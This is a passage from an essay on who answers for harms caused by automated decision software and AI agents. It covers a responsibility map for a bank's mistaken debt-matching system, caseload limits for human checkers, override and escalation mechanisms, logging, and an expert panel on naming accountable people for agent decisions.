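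The method starts by choosing one outcome and drawing the chain of events and people that caused it. It then adds each person's or company's tasks and duties, and checks whether these were clear, achievable and free of conflict. These steps come before asking who might be legally liable, and who had enough knowledge and control to be morally responsible.

The analysis is useful largely because it splits the accident into smaller events. The remote operator isn't morally responsible for failing to steer, because the connection had been lost. But if the operator could have warned the other crew and didn't, that separate omission may deserve blame. The ship's owner could have had the cameras cleaned, and the manufacturer could have decided that the collision-avoidance system wasn't ready.

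The same method works for the bank customer whom the software confused with a stranger who had unpaid debts. The details below are invented, and a real map would need the bank's records:

| | Could have known | Could have changed | May fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | how often the matching rule confuses two people | the rule, and whether the software flags a weak match | selling a rule without testing it properly |
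| **Bank executive** | that nobody at the bank had tested the matching | whether to buy the software, and whether it could refuse people without a full check | letting untested software refuse customers |
| **Branch manager** | that several customers had complained about debts that weren't theirs | whether head office heard about the complaints | ignoring the pattern |
| **Employee** | the score, a one-line reason and whatever the customer said | whether the customer's objection went any further | failing to pass on the objection |

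The employee's share of the responsibility is small, but not necessarily zero. If the customer says "I've never borrowed from that company" and the employee does nothing, the employee resembles a remote operator who could have raised the alarm. If the bank gave the employee the full file and the power to reverse refusals, the employee would be more responsible.

The executive might reply that nobody could have foreseen the mistake. In a doctoral thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, Porter traces moral responsibility to the people who delegated the task. That is fair to an executive who never asked for a test, but it seems harsh on one who commissioned thorough tests and was unlucky. Even then, the bank might still owe the customer compensation.

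Drawing such a map takes little more than a few people's time. But the bank might draw it only after a complaint and leave the executive out. The map would be more useful if the bank drew it before the software went live, with the employee present. An almost empty row for the employee would then be a reason to redesign the job. Porter and colleagues say their method can also be used in advance like this, but their worked example is fictional and doesn't test whether organisations that use the method treat staff more fairly.

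### What an office could change

The simplest way to protect a checker's time is to limit how many cases they check. US federal rules let a laboratory worker screen at most 100 slides of cells for signs of cancer in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. That averages 4.8 minutes a slide, twice as long as the clerk has for a claim. The rules also forbid laboratories to use the maximum as a performance target, which matters because managers can easily turn a limit into a quota. If the benefits office limited its clerk to 100 claims a day, it would have to pay for a second clerk. Uber limited its operators' hours at the wheel after the Tempe crash, but it added a second person and an attention monitor at the same time, so the effect of the limit can't be isolated.

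People who override an algorithm need protection from punishment, as the EU now requires for those who oversee platforms' software. But not every override has to take effect. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses an algorithm to help screen reports of child neglect and abuse, has required a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Green lists this requirement among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate. It could prevent bad overrides, but it could also discourage good ones, as Sterz and colleagues warn.

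The office could instead let the clerk mark a claim as doubtful, without giving a reason, and have a colleague decide it from scratch. Suppose the clerk marks the 12 claims a day they would otherwise override. The colleague would need 4.8 hours to decide them, at 24 minutes each. If the colleague gets 5% of them wrong, that adds about 0.6 errors to the two the clerk missed, for a total of 2.6 a day, compared with 12 if every override took effect and four with no clerk. But doubtful claims are probably harder than average, and if the colleague got 20% wrong, the total would be 4.4, slightly worse than the software alone. The office would have to measure the colleague's error rate, but at least the clerk could express a doubt without having to be right.

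The authority to stop a system should depend on what the system does. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone working beside a factory robot might need a stop button, while someone using software that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard an output and report the problem. The clerk might need something in between, such as the power to pause all refusals of seasonal workers until somebody has checked how the software reads their payslips. Some of the burden would fall on claimants, since a pause also delays correct decisions. Deloitte, a consultancy, advises companies to build override privileges and escalation paths into their systems, but this advice is not the result of a trial.

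Pausing the refusals also doesn't fix the software. If it makes four errors a day about seasonal workers, it makes 1,000 in a year of 250 working days, and a clerk who catches half of them lets 500 through. One correction to the software could prevent all of them, so a report that reaches the developer may prevent more errors than a year of checking. Aviation has a model for such reports. NASA collects confidential reports of hazards and mistakes from American pilots, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The pilots report to an agency that doesn't employ them, but the clerk's report might go to the manager who chose the software.

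A log could help the clerk if a complaint comes months later. It would record which documents were on the screen, which the clerk opened, how long the clerk had and how many claims were waiting. Unlike a file of override reports, it would cover the decisions the clerk signed. It wouldn't always help, because it might show that the clerk never opened the payslip. The bigger danger is that the employer would use the log to rank staff by speed. An agreement on logging would need to rule that out and give workers access to their own records.

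When an error harms someone, the office can review the design and staffing as well as the clerk's conduct. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* urges leaders to build shared accounts of a failure instead of assigning blame. Guidance from NHS England goes further and tells investigators of patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause", because people associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think that worry is overstated, since causing something is only one condition for being to blame for it. They are right, because the office is unlikely to change the quota if reviewers can't say it caused the missed errors.

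An account that divides responsibility can also protect the executive, if it spreads the blame so widely that nobody has to answer for the failure. A thorough review doesn't guarantee a fair result for the worker either. The NTSB documented Uber's failings in detail, but still named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause.

### A name for every decision

Companies now face the same problem with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In September 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review and the Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether they agreed that "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Of the 29 who responded, 72% agreed, 17% disagreed and 10% were neutral, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026).

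The panellist Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, pointed out that engineers mean something different by autonomy than philosophers or lawyers do. He warned that firms and governments can launder responsibility more easily when people talk as if agents "decide". The article on AIhub similarly contrasts Kant's idea of autonomy, the capacity to give oneself moral law, with the engineer's, which is working without a person's real-time direction. The distinction is sound, but how people talk about AI may matter more in some workplaces than in others. In the experiment with ALEX-3, calling an AI an employee shifted some accountability from managers to the AI, but only at companies that already listed AI agents on their org charts.

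In their article about the panel, Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe give two pieces of advice that seem to conflict. One is "Name a human accountable for every decision", because courts, regulators and boards need somebody to hold responsible. The other is "Govern the system, not the agent", which extends responsibility to the developers, the company using the agent and the people who defined its task.

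SmarterArticles argues that naming a responsible person is much easier than building a system of shared responsibility, and that the person named may be the nearest employee. The risk grows with the volume of decisions. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, a person who has to answer for each one has less than three seconds per decision in an eight-hour shift, and would serve only as a moral shield.

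The two pieces of advice fit together better if "every decision" includes the decisions to buy the agent, define its task, test it and set the caseload. A named person can be responsible for each of these, and would usually have had some control over it. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* proposes something similar, with separate accountability for the people who build, train and tune agents. The bank employee could then be responsible for passing on a customer's objection, and a named executive for letting the software refuse people. The experiments on checking suggest that accountability helps people who are able to find and fix errors, and this arrangement would keep that benefit.

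But the advice doesn't require a company to choose those names. A bank could fully follow the first recommendation by printing the employee's name on every refusal. An outsider would find it much harder to tell whether the bank had followed the second. A regulator would have to ask for the names of the people who approved the purchase and set the caseload, as well as the name on the refusal letter.

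The dissenters also have a point. Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, arguing that governance doesn't necessarily fail when it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. "Will fail" is a strong prediction, and a vote of 29 experts can't confirm it. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would not treat agents that way for high-stakes decisions, but said "for other contexts, it may be just fine".

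Walsh's position is close to the bottom left cell of Green's table, where a trustworthy algorithm makes decisions that need little discretion. A bank might let well-tested software approve small overdrafts without making an employee responsible for each one. The bank would still be responsible for mistakes, and no employee would have to pretend to have checked the approvals. Customers refused by the software would still need someone who could change the decision.
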